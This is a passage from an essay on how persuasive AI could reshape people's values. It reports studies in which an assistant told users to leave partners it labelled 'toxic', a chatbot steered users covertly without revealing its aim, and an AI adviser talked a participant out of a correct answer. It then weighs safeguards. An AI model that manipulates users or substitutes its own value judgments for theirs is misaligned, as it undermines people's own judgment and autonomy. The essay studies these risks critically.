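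The experiments also measure influence without separating manipulation from good argument. A philosophy seminar might produce similar results, and Lyu's participants heard reasons and made their final judgments alone, so the ownership objection has little force against their new views. The reliability objection has more force, because someone who learns that she now cares more about rules because a computer assigned her to one chatbot rather than the other is in much the same position as Cohen's twins.

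### Asking an assistant what is right

The AI in experiments like these has been told to change people's minds, but in ordinary use people often ask an assistant to decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for conversations in which users handed over moral judgments, which gives the assistant a chance to replace the user's values with its own. In one group of conversations, people asked whether a partner was manipulating them or whether they were in the wrong themselves. The assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without asking what they wanted from a relationship.

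Severe cases of this kind made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers also counted moderate cases, and cases in which an assistant might distort someone's beliefs or actions. Together these made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users who handed over moral judgments nearly always asked for the verdict themselves and rarely disputed it.

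Sharma and colleagues found no case in which an assistant had clearly distorted someone's value judgments, but they explain that this is weak evidence, because they could detect such a case only if the user came to regret the judgment and said so in the same conversation. Some users did return to complain about messages the assistant had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". But a search for regret will miss the people whose values have changed most thoroughly because, like Elsa with her love of jazz, they would not complain about the change.

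Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This may mean that people sometimes reasonably want to defer to someone else. But if developers train assistants on such ratings, or people choose advisers by how satisfying they are, assistants that give moral verdicts could become more common whether or not the verdicts are good.

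### Safeguards and how they could fail

Alice and Bob could agree not to manipulate each other, and Christiano suggests that whole societies could adopt norms of this kind. He thinks they may need to do this early if people are starting to suspect one another. A rule against lying would help, but the conspiracy experiment shows that it would not be enough. A limit on how much anyone may say, and how fast, would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to judge what was said. At a debater's pace, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who were still quite persuasive.

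A broader ban on manipulation would need someone to decide what counts. If believers in large families controlled that decision, they could classify every argument for having fewer children as manipulation. A limit on length gives the enforcer less power, but it favours views that people can explain quickly.

Small groups whose members trust one another could keep outside persuaders away. The commenter who asked about Bob's good faith expected such groups to keep deliberating even if persuasion became extremely powerful, but thought mistrust would stop them from sharing what they learned with everyone else. Trust can also be misplaced. In one conversation that Jones and colleagues describe, an AI adviser gave four correct answers and then talked the participant out of a fifth correct answer. Elsa's cult was probably a high-trust community too, and a group that keeps outsiders away can also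 keep its members from hearing criticism.

Slowing down would give the effects of persuasion time to fade. If Alice had to wait ten months before acting on anything Bob convinced her of, only about a seventh of the effect of one conversation would remain, on the 2026 figures. But Bob could talk to her again every week. The researchers also did not test whether good arguments last longer than bad ones, so a delay might weaken both. Gandhi could still take all hundred pills if he waited a year between them. Whoever sets the pace also decides how long present arrangements last, so people who benefit from those arrangements, such as slaveholders, have a reason to keep delaying.

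Alice could also consult several AI advisers with different views, so that one could supply facts another left out. This seems to be the best protection against selective truth-telling. It would not guarantee a fair contest, since one adviser might be more persuasive than the others. The advisers might also differ less than they appear to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind persuasive AI could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models argue for. If one company supplied all of Alice's advisers, she might never notice that a view was missing.

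It is also unclear how an adviser should behave. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill hopes that AI advisers will push back where appropriate, "gently guiding the user to have more enlightened aims". He compares this to a president having advisers with moral character instead of cronies and yes-men. Sharma and colleagues think that an AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, however well-intentioned it is. They would rather it helped people clarify what they already care about.

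Both positions have some merit. The man who despised his neighbours needed an adviser who would tell him things he didn't want to hear. But a company that gave the same gentle guide to a billion people could change what humanity values without anyone deciding that it should. Telling advisers only to ask questions would not prevent this. Teng and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to steer people by using questions and comparisons, without judging them or revealing which way it was trying to move their ratings. An adviser that openly says "I think you're wrong, and here is why" at least gives Alice reasons she can dispute.

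The remaining safeguard, limiting binding commitments, can work even if nobody recognizes the manipulation. If Bob misleads Alice today but she can't commit her resources permanently, she may discover the mistake before it matters. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later.

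Expiry dates limit the harm that persuasion can do, but they don make people any harder to persuade. Every renewal gives persuaders another opportunity, so a good constitution would have to survive a new campaign against it every 19 years. Somebody also has to enforce the expiry dates, perhaps against people who have thought carefully and want to make a lasting promise. Gandhi could stop after five pills only because he had arranged for a friend to hold him to that limit. If a law had forbidden that arrangement to keep his options open, nothing would have stopped him from taking the rest.
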